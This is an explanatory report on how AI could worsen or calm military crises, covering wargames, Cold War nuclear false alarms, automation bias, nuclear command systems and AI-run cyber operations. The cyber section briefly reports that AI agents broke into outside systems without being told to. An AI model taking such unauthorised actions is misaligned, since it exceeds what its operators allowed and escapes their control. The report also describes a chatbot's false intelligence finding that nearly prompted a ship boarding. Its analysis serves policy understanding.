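# AI and conflict escalation: how crises could worsen, what could calm them, and how civil-society groups can explore both

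## What is conflict escalation, and where does AI enter it?

Conflict escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. De-escalation means steps that reduce either one. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when strategists worried that a local clash between American and Soviet forces could end in nuclear war. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now part of the subject because armed forces use it to find targets, advise commanders and guide weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, define AI broadly, as computing techniques for problems that previously required human thought, such as recognising objects or handling language. No AI system is known to have started a war. The worry is about crises, when leaders have to judge a rival's intentions quickly and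 with poor information.

The Hoover Institution's *U.S.‐PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), a briefing for a wargame, shows the difficulty through a fictional crisis. In a wargame, people play opposing sides and their decisions change what happens next. In this one, an American carrier group is sailing near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese militia boats crowd a damaged destroyer and fire light weapons at a helicopter, and the American commander holds fire. The crews are overstretched, so the commander asks for permission to switch on a new AI system that links all the group's ship defences, tells friend from foe and ranks targets. The system can wait for a person to approve each shot or fire on its own, which raises combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 per cent. Nobody has used it in a crisis before.

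The players have to advise the president on whether to allow it. Suppose the president does, and the system, running on its own, sinks a militia boat that was only harassing the destroyer. Officials in Washington must find out whether the software malfunctioned or followed its rules. Officials in Beijing know that an American warship has killed Chinese sailors and must decide whether to believe an American statement that it was a mistake. Neither government can choose a sensible response until it has decided why the system fired.

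### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

The simplest form of escalation is deliberate, when a government knowingly crosses a line. In 1917 Germany's leaders let their submarines sink merchant ships without warning, hoping to cripple the British war economy. They accepted the risk of bringing the United States into the war but misjudged how soon that would happen.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that takes it does not expect the other to see it as escalatory. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under American command pushed into North Korea. American officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China's leaders tried to warn them, but too indirectly, and then sent in an army that prolonged the war by more than two years. Even with hindsight, historians long assumed that the approach to the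 Chinese border had provoked China, but later work on Chinese records suggests that the provocation was the crossing of the 38th parallel, much further south.

Accidental escalation comes from an act nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised strike. On 24 August 1940, a small group of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against British cities.

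The distinction matters because the remedies differ and can conflict. Threats may deter a side from escalating deliberately, but they don't help when a side doesn't realize it is escalating. That side needs to know where its rival's red lines are. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment and disciplined forces. Putting forces on high alert to deter an attack, for example, makes accidents more likely.

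AI blurs these categories somewhat. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the American think tank CNAS, points out that an autonomous system can follow its programming without fault and still do something its commander would never have wanted. While a human officer can work with an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", Horowitz and Scharre held that even the most advanced AI of the time could not. That part of their argument is now dated, since the large language models behind today's chatbots (AI trained on huge amounts of text) handle loosely worded instructions well. But Rickli and Knappe's *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026) found that the vast majority of AI in weapons systems is still rule-based.

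### The ladder, and the temptation to strike first

The best-known model of escalation is the ladder that the American strategist Herman Kahn described in *On Escalation* (1965). It has 44 rungs, from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war, and more than half involve some use of nuclear weapons. The ladder made it easier to see the many points at which a dispute can stop before it becomes a catastrophe.

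The ladder metaphor also misleads in two ways. People climb ladders on purpose, but states can slip into a worse conflict without meaning to. A ladder's rungs also have a single order, while rivals often disagree about which step is bigger. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target simply because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict as a major escalation. A navy might likewise see "autonomous" as one setting on a ship's defences, while its rival sees it as a new kind of war.

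Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first. Let S be the loss a leader expects from being struck first, F the loss from striking first and absorbing the retaliation, and p the chance that the rival is about to strike. Waiting has an expected loss of p × S and striking has a loss of F, so striking looks better whenever p is greater than F/S. If retaliation would be so heavy that F is as large as S, no value of p makes a first strike worthwhile, and the crisis is stable. If a first strike could destroy most of the rival's missiles, F drops. With F at 20 and S at 100, a leader who puts the chance of attack at 25 per cent has a reason to strike first. The rival can make the same calculation, and so has more reason to fear an attack.

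This is theory, and it leaves out most of what makes real leaders hesitate, but it shows two ways AI could do damage. A false warning raises p, and software that makes hidden missiles easier to find lowers F.

### Misperception and the security dilemma

A leader's estimate of p comes largely from beliefs formed long before the crisis, according to the American political scientist Robert Jervis. His *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) draws on psychology and diplomatic history to argue that decision-makers fit new evidence to what they already think. They tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is, and they assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. If Jervis is right, Beijing's officials would be inclined to read the sinking near Taiwan as policy, and Washington's would be puzzled by that interpretation.

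The Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964 is the closest real event to this. Two American destroyers defended themselves for hours against an attack that never took place. Every decision that followed the false report was deliberate, including the American air strikes on North Vietnamese naval facilities and Congress's authorisation, days later, for the president to use force in the region.

Jervis also wrote the standard account of the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive steps look threatening to the other, whose own precautions then look threatening in turn. The dilemma is worst when defensive and offensive weapons look alike and when attacking is easier than defending. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, explains why in a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, part of an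 exchange from a Track II dialogue (regular talks between non-officials from rival countries, here the United States and China). The same software may run in civilian and military networks, and an observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that carries AI from one that does not. Opening the systems to inspection could expose weaknesses to a rival's spies.

Fear of falling behind can also push armed forces to cut testing short, which Horowitz and Scharre, writing for CNAS, call a "race to the bottom" on safety. They add that AI could prevent some miscalculations by improving intelligence, which would make military strength easier to judge.

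### Where AI enters

*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) criticizes treating “military AI” as one thing, and the differences between systems matter a great deal for escalation. AI can enter a crisis at five points, and by late 2026 it is in use at all of them, though to very different degrees.

A government's picture of events begins with intelligence analysis and warning. Software sifts satellite images, drone video and written reports and flags what looks important. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir built. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it has more than 100,000 users. Ukraine's forces use another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, to map the probable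 positions of Russian guns, tanks and troops. An error at this stage gives a false picture to everyone who later relies on the analysis.

Decision-support systems analyse information and suggest options while a person decides. Maven does this as well, and American officials credit it with helping identify more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* lists two Israeli targeting systems, Lavender and Gospel, as already deployed in active conflict. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that such systems could cause accidental escalation if they fail, are hacked or meet circumstances unlike their training data. Software that helps write whole campaign plans is less mature. The Pentagon ordered a prototype called Thunderforge in March 2025, and Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense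 and Security* (2026) quotes current American policy as calling for AI-enabled support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it.

Autonomous weapons, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Partial autonomy is routine in Ukraine, where an operator picks the target and software steers the last stretch, even after jamming has cut the radio link. A more fully autonomous weapon has probably now been used there too. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no radio link flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where its software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks. It missed, struck an apartment building and killed three people. One analyst, in the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, calls this the first documented case of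 civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. A weapons specialist, in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), considers it a less complete form of autonomy, because people had chosen the petrol station and the software only the aim point. They disagree about how large an area a person can choose and still count as having picked the target. The strike came in the fifth year of a war, so it is weak evidence of how a government would interpret such an attack during a tense peace.

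The newest AI systems in this area are agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They are used mostly in cyber operations. The AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese actors had used agents in an espionage campaign against 30 organisations, including government agencies. Publicly known military agents are mainly still in development. *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, summarises an American audit of ten military and intelligence AI projects. One is a system of agents for cyber operations that US Cyber Command is building with Johns Hopkins University.

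Finally, AI can affect the information that leaders and the public see. Rickli and Knappe note that a large disinformation campaign needed a well-funded "troll factory" a decade ago and now needs one person with generative AI. They forecast that swarms of AI agents will eventually run whole campaigns. In a crisis, a forged message between governments could be worse. Kahl suggests that the United States and China promise never to use AI to imitate each other's official communications, and agree on ways to verify voice and text.

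### Two routes to a worse crisis

Sisson divides an "AI-powered military crisis" into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. In the Taiwan case, the initiation is a software error or the president's decision to switch the system on, the action is the firing, the effect is the sailors' deaths, and the response is whatever Beijing does next. Misperception and speed can both make the crisis worse. Misperception does so when the injured side misjudges what happened or why. Speed leaves less time for that judgment, which makes mistakes more likely, and both sides may make several more moves before any leader has heard of the first. If the response also relies on AI, there is another chance of failure.

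A commentary from CNAS (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reason to doubt that machines will start a war by themselves. It is a weaker reason to doubt that misperception could lead to war, because the leaders who acted on the false report from the Gulf of Tonkin did authorise what followed. How far it eases concerns about speed depends on how much authority governments give machines in advance, and history has few examples of governments doing that.

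Direct evidence on AI and escalation is scarce. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war, and the only nuclear attacks, in 1945, were on a country that had no nuclear weapons. Sisson finds no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered crisis. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the same exchange, attributes this to the lack of data on real AI failures in military settings, which governments have strong reasons to keep secret. Researchers therefore rely on older crises that involved no AI, on current wars in which AI is used but nuclear weapons are not, and on games and simulations, such as the fictional US–China crisis that 107 national security experts played for *Human vs. Machine* (2024).

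## How could AI lead a nuclear-armed state to misread an attack?

The false alarms of the Cold War involved no AI, but historians know what failed and who noticed. Understanding how a warning reaches a leader makes these cases easier to follow.

### From sensor to leader

NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) covers the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and officers at a warning centre in Colorado judge whether the signal is genuine. Ground radars detect the warheads later, once the warheads have risen above the horizon. This provides a separate check, since a fault that causes a false reading on an infrared camera should not cause one on a radar. Senior commanders brief the president by phone, the president chooses among prepared options, and the order goes to the missile crews.

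The times below are approximate and describe a Russian land-based missile aimed at the United States.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 1 | Satellites detect the launch |
| 2 to 5 | Officers assess the signal and alert commanders |
| 10 to 15 | Radars confirm the warheads' course; commanders brief the president |
| Up to about 20 | The president decides |
| 20 to 25 | Crews receive the order and launch from their silos |
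| About 30 | The warheads land |

A missile from a submarine near the coast could land in 10 to 15 minutes, leaving almost no time for the steps in the middle of the table. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

Most of the pressure to launch quickly comes from missiles in fixed silos, because an attacker knows where they are. A president who wants to use them has to fire before the incoming warheads land, which strategists call launch on warning. The president could instead wait and rely on submarines at sea, which should survive.

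New weapons may further shorten the time leaders have to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional decision window at 15 to 30 minutes and estimates that hypersonic glide weapons, which steer around sensors and defences, cut it to less than ten. This probably overstates the change for countries with good satellites, which would still detect the launch but would lose early radar confirmation and a clear idea of the target. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have only a few minutes whichever weapon is used.

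### Alarms that people caught

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

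The following June, the displays again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed nothing, and the inconsistent numbers made officers suspicious. The cause was a failing 46-cent computer chip that was putting 2s in place of zeros in routine messages.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellites misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines and reported five American missiles. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, and he reported a malfunction. He also knew that the system was new and untested, as Getto (2026) notes in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*.

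It is hard to say how close this came to war. Petrov told the BBC that if he had passed on the report, "nobody would have said a word against it". His superiors would still have had a few minutes in which Soviet radars failed to confirm the attack, but during that time they would have believed that missiles were probably on their way.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators tracked a rocket rising off Norway that looked like an American submarine-launched missile. It was a scientific rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch, and he conferred with his commanders until tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how alarmed he was.

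The most dangerous of these episodes, which did not involve warning sensors, took place on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but the submarine's officers apparently never received it. They were exhausted, short of air and out of contact with Moscow, and they had a nuclear torpedo aboard. By several accounts the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war had begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling on the submarine, talked him out of it. These accounts, which crew members gave decades later, differ on details, including whether the submarine had already surfaced.

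In both the 1995 and 1962 cases, sensors detected real events, but a message explaining them did not get through. Better detection software would not have helped in either case.

### What an alarm is worth

How much a leader should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

Suppose a system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.01 per cent of checks when there is no attack. Suppose also that in calm times the chance of an attack at any check is one in a million. Out of a billion checks, 1,000 would coincide with attacks, and the system would catch 999 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would signal a real attack.

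Now suppose a crisis has raised the prior chance of an attack to one in a thousand. Out of a million checks, 1,000 coincide with attacks, and the system again catches 999. The other 999,000 checks produce about 100 false alarms. Of the roughly 1,099 alarms, 999, or about 91 per cent, now signal a real attack.

In symbols, with p for the prior chance, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

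chance of attack given an alarm = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The sensor is the same in both cases. The only change is in p, a judgement about the rival's intentions, which are what leaders misjudge most often. With the losses used earlier to illustrate crisis stability (20 for striking first, 100 for being struck first), striking looked better whenever the chance of an attack was above 20 per cent. A leader using those numbers would ignore the alarm in calm times and launch in the crisis.

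Raising the software's detection rate from 99.9 to 100 per cent has almost no effect on either result. Cutting false alarms tenfold is valuable, but the remaining ones are more convincing, because an alarm would then mean a 9 per cent chance of a real attack in calm times and a 99 per cent chance in the crisis.

Checking a second sensor helps much more. If an independent system with the same error rates shows nothing, the chance of a real attack in the crisis case drops from 91 per cent to about 1 per cent. American officers did something close to this in 1979 and 1980 when they checked with the satellite and radar stations. This check works only if the two systems fail for different reasons. If a single AI model combined the satellite and radar data before anyone saw either, one mistake in the model could produce both the alarm and its confirmation.

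### False and spoofed alarms

AI would be added to an early-warning process that already relies heavily on machines. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the current American systems as semi-automated. Older automation follows fixed rules, so it treats the same input the same way every time, a property that Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) emphasises. Machine-learning systems instead learn patterns from examples.

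The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that engineers would have to train the software on simulated nuclear attacks because nobody has much data on real ones. A simulation contains only the confusing cases its designers thought of, and they may miss one like the sunlight on clouds that caused a false alarm in 1983. The false-alarm rate in the calculation above therefore holds only for conditions that resemble the tests. A severe crisis, with unusual numbers of aircraft, missiles and jammers in use, may not resemble them.

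Horowitz also warns that rivals or third parties might hack or spoof such a system. A third party that wanted the two sides to fight would have a clearer motive than a nuclear rival, since a rival that faked an attack would invite retaliation for something it hadn't done. A rival might gain more by teaching operators to ignore alarms, or by making them doubt a real one. Intruders in the warning networks could try either.

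Even the suspicion of tampering could make commanders hesitate over a real attack. If they think tampering has raised the false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 1 per cent, an alarm in the crisis case means a 9 per cent chance of attack instead of 91. They would be right to hesitate at those odds, even though the attack might be real. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, made a similar point about military information in general. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), he warns that simple AI tools are eroding leaders' confidence in digital information.

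The officer on watch may also have a harder job than Petrov, who had one alarm to think about. Getto suggests that a modern system might give an officer dozens of simultaneous alerts, each labelled high-confidence. Five missiles looked odd to Petrov because he had an idea of what a real attack would look like. An officer who spends years approving the software's conclusions may never form such an idea.

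### Advice that leaders trust too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers have found it in experiments, and Horowitz gives a wartime example. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, partly because their crews trusted the system's identification of friend and foe too much.

The closest known case to an AI-driven crisis between nuclear powers happened in the spring of 2026, and CNN reported it in September, citing four anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, an American special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot's answer, which combined public information with secret intercepts, was that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst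 used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

The United States was then at war with Iran, partly over nuclear weapons. The military prepared to send armed personnel aboard the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the material, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor the command involved has issued a statement.

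One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes stakes as high as human extinction. Both claims seem overstated, since the United States has boarded foreign ships before without going to war, and China would have had several ways to respond. The case is still worrying, because nobody who handled the report caught the mistake until the aircraft were flying. The war also made the story plausible, much as a crisis does in the false-alarm calculation. And once the finding was in the standard format, its readers probably could not easily tell that a chatbot had produced it.

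Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, had warned about roughly this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He thinks that AI outside the nuclear system may be a more immediate risk than AI inside it. Chatbots and image-recognition tools shape ordinary intelligence assessments, some of which end up in nuclear planning, and leaders may not know that AI played any part. He proposes explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. The case of the Chinese ship suggests that disclosure would have to cover much more, since nobody involved was planning for nuclear war.

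Trusting AI too little is also dangerous, because a commander might disregard software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. Horowitz allows that slightly too little trust could be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias.

### Entanglement

Nuclear and conventional forces often share sensors, networks or missiles, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Strategists call this entanglement. The American satellites that would warn of a nuclear attack also track conventional missiles. If China disabled them to protect its conventional missiles in a war over Taiwan, Washington would have to consider whether Beijing was preparing a nuclear strike. Some Chinese missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so an American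 strike on a launcher could unintentionally destroy part of China's nuclear force.

AI could make a misreading more likely by recommending strikes on purely military grounds. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, gives a hypothetical case from Stephen Herzog, who studies nuclear weapons at the Middlebury Institute. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, and the launch fails. A battle-management system then recommends using a submarine just off the Chinese coast, which can hit the target sooner. This makes operational sense, but it cuts the time China has to work out whether the attack is nuclear from minutes to seconds. The system would take account of that danger only if someone had designed it to. Congress rejected a similar idea in the 2000s, when it declined to fund the deployment of conventional warheads on Trident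 submarine missiles, largely because Russia might mistake one for a nuclear attack.

A state may find it difficult to tell which of its own networks are part of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because the boundary is so unclear. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and many ordinary networks feed or could feed into them. An attacker would know much less about these arrangements than the state itself.

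The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the best real example of entanglement so far. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May fired missiles at sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Both sides then used drones, missiles and aircraft. On 10 May, the day the fighting stopped, India struck several air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later claimed that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile heading for Nur Khan was nuclear.

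Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear weapons-related infrastructure, and adds that India launched "such an attack" in 2025. Kimball probably means Indian commanders' attack on Nur Khan, an important air base near nuclear command facilities. The base's location created the nuclear risk, and there is no public evidence that AI chose the target. India denied online rumours that it had also hit a suspected nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills.

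AI contributed to the flood of false information. A fake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. Keating describes the conflict as probably the first between nuclear-armed rivals in which both sides used AI-augmented weapons and AI-generated misinformation. Keating thinks the misinformation pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions. That is plausible, since it inflamed public opinion, but its effect is hard to separate from that of decades of hostility and a massacre. Much of the false material was old footage or video game clips, which need no AI. Nobody has shown that a fake changed a military decision. The conflict lasted four days, and Indian and Pakistani officers agreed the ceasefire in a direct phone call.

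### Fear of a disarming strike or a sudden defeat

A country can misread an attack because it expects one. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Most nuclear-armed countries protect it by hiding some missiles on mobile launchers or submarines. If AI could find these missiles, leaders might think they would lose by hesitating. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation raised this worry in a piece published by the World Economic Forum (2018).

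Chinese military researchers appear to take this risk seriously. A *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies in November 2026 found that China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles (Stanciuc, 2026). China has about 620 warheads, compared with around 3,700 in the US military stockpile and 4,400 in Russia's. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut the American nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). The 90-second figure is a scenario, and the review doesn't show that AI can already find China's missiles.

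Horowitz points out that an attacker must not only find the launchers but also track them all at the same moment, pass on their locations and hit them before they move. As another illustration, suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average ten survive, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about one in 38,000. With a 99 per cent chance for each, it is still only 37 per cent. Those odds should put off any sane attacker. But the defender may look at the average number of survivors (ten in the first case, one in the second), subtract what missile defences might stop, and decide that it has no reliable deterrent left.

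It is harder to judge whether AI could expose submarines. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones and sensors can make the oceans transparent, because small vehicles have little power and communication under water is difficult. Two former American officials disagree about this in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, and neither can cite public test results. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, doesn't think it is close to happening. Chris McGuire calls himself "profoundly worried" and would not bet on submarines staying hidden for another five to ten years. He argues that AI is good at picking faint signals out of noise, so fainter and fainter signals are enough to reveal a submarine.

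A government that doubts its second strike, even wrongly, may build more weapons, disperse them, let local commanders launch them or prepare to launch on warning. China has built about 320 new silos and tested a submarine-launched missile in July 2026. According to the *New York Times*, its worries about AI could make it less open to limits on its arsenal, though the build-up also has other motives and started well before the current AI boom. A move to launch on warning would matter most for the risk of misreading an attack, because China's leaders would have the same few minutes to decide as American and Russian leaders, while relying on a much newer warning system.

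AI could also make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told Keating that if AI helped the United States win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. Keating adds that AI-enabled intelligence could make "decapitation" strikes on leaders easier, and that the killing of Iran's supreme leader in 2026 may have made such strikes more vivid to Kim Jong Un and Vladimir Putin. Horowitz replies that nuclear plans already allow for conventional defeat, even a sudden one. That is a fair point, but a plan written for a war of weeks may work badly in a war of days, and a leader who expects a decapitation strike will tend to read an ambiguous radar track as the start of one.

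### The case that AI could make warning safer

McGuire thinks keeping AI out of NC3 altogether would be a serious mistake, because AI could greatly improve warning and detection. If software recognised or ruled out a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to think. Horowitz makes the same argument and adds that tired or badly trained people also cause many errors. Software could plausibly have recognised the 1980 messages as nonsense within seconds, or matched Norway's announcement to the rocket in 1995.

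A president also has very little help today in choosing a response. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that an AI tool could let the president ask for new options, such as ones that spare particular targets, and see the likely casualties of each. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* goes further, arguing that refusing to use AI for analysis would itself be risky because planners would rely on narrower evidence.

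How much this helps depends on whether governments use the time saved in detection to give leaders longer to decide or to launch faster. The Chinese researchers who wrote about 90 seconds evidently expect a faster launch. If the extra time goes to human deliberation and the AI remains one of several independent sources, the optimists are probably right about false alarms. Their case is weaker on entanglement and the fear of a first strike, where better American software is part of what worries China.

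A stronger objection is that states will never delegate a launch to a machine. AI Frontiers gives several reasons. There is no training data from nuclear wars, and AI systems remain vulnerable to manipulated inputs. Leaders don't want to give up their most important decision, least of all authoritarian leaders, who distrust even their own officers. The United States and China have both endorsed human control over nuclear use. Nuclear targets are also mostly large, fixed and chosen in advance, so armed forces need AI less for nuclear strikes than for a fast conventional campaign.

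This rules out the film scenario in which a computer decides to launch, but not the four pathways, because in each of them a person gives the order. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the *New York Times* that nobody is handing the launch decision to AI, but that AI will shape everything a leader relies on to decide whether to launch.

### What is known about the American, Chinese and Russian systems

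Very little about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is public. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe both the United States and China as opaque on the subject.

Since 2022, US policy has been to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that in practice this has also meant people checking what the warning systems report, so the policy should cover warning as well as launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it subordinate to human authority. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on whether or how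 to integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications (Hirsh 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*).

Experts don't fully agree on how far nuclear-armed states have integrated AI into their nuclear systems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any of them intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. In February 2026 Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs of deeper integration in both American and Chinese nuclear-related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A year after Shanahan's assessment, Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to integrate AI tools into their NC3 systems. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since Shanahan was writing about direct integration and expected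 AI to spread through the surrounding systems anyway. Some of it may reflect real change, since armed forces adopted AI quickly during that year.

The best evidence against an AI role in China's launch decisions is a study, cited by AI Frontiers, of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese armed forces. None concerned nuclear decisions, but this is suggestive at most, because the most sensitive projects would probably not appear in published requests. China's Rocket Force, which controls most of the country's nuclear missiles, is studying how AI could help missiles get through defences. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that two Chinese military institutes have also warned that AI could amplify false data and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. Chinese officers evidently worry about their own systems as well as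 American ones.

Russia is at least a partial exception to the rule that no state automates nuclear launch. In the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. Horowitz writes that most accounts agree on the basic design. If the system detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If it got no answer, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets carrying the launch order. Experts disagree about the details and about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it existed and was on duty. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to it in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in the summer of 2025, and Trump responded by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines.

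No public evidence shows that Perimeter uses modern AI, and its condition in 2026 is unknown. McGuire thinks Russia has Perimeter because its leaders trust their people and procedures less than American leaders trust theirs. Horowitz expects the states least sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be the most tempted by automation, and names Russia, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. Russia has also been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and Putin announced a successful test in October 2025.

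Perimeter could in principle calm a crisis, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning and can wait to see whether the missiles are real. But conventional strikes that killed the leadership and cut communications would produce the loss of contact that helps trigger the system. Its own sensors would then be the only remaining safeguard against a launch order in a conventional war.

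## How could AI-run cyber operations turn into a crisis between states?

A government can misread an intrusion into its computer networks, just as it can misread a radar warning, and it often has less information to go on. Radar shows where a missile came from and roughly where it will land, but a government that finds an intruder in its network may not know who is behind the intrusion or what would have happened next. AI agents make both harder to determine. In the summer of 2026, it became public that agents had broken into outside systems without anyone telling them to.

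### Spying and preparing an attack look alike

An intruder who wants to steal secrets and one who wants to shut down a power station begin in the same way. Both have to get into the network, learn its layout and make sure they can come back. Their aims become apparent only when they start copying files or damaging systems. A defender who finds an intruder before then has to guess the aim, and even a correct guess may not stay correct, because access gained for spying can be used for sabotage later.

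Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) applies Jervis's security dilemma to cyber operations. States break into rivals' networks partly to defend themselves, since this is a good way to learn what attacks a rival is planning. The rival finds the intruder, sees a threat and responds with intrusions of its own.

The choice of target sometimes reveals the purpose of an intrusion. In February 2024 American agencies announced that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases for at least five years. They concluded, largely because the networks held little worth stealing, that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a war. China denied involvement. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused American spies of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official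 time, which banks, power grids and communications depend on. Both accusations may well be true. But investigators had months to reach these conclusions and were not working during a military crisis.

### Finding out who did it

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders got into unclassified computers at several American military bases. Officials seriously considered whether Iraq was responsible. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had coached them.

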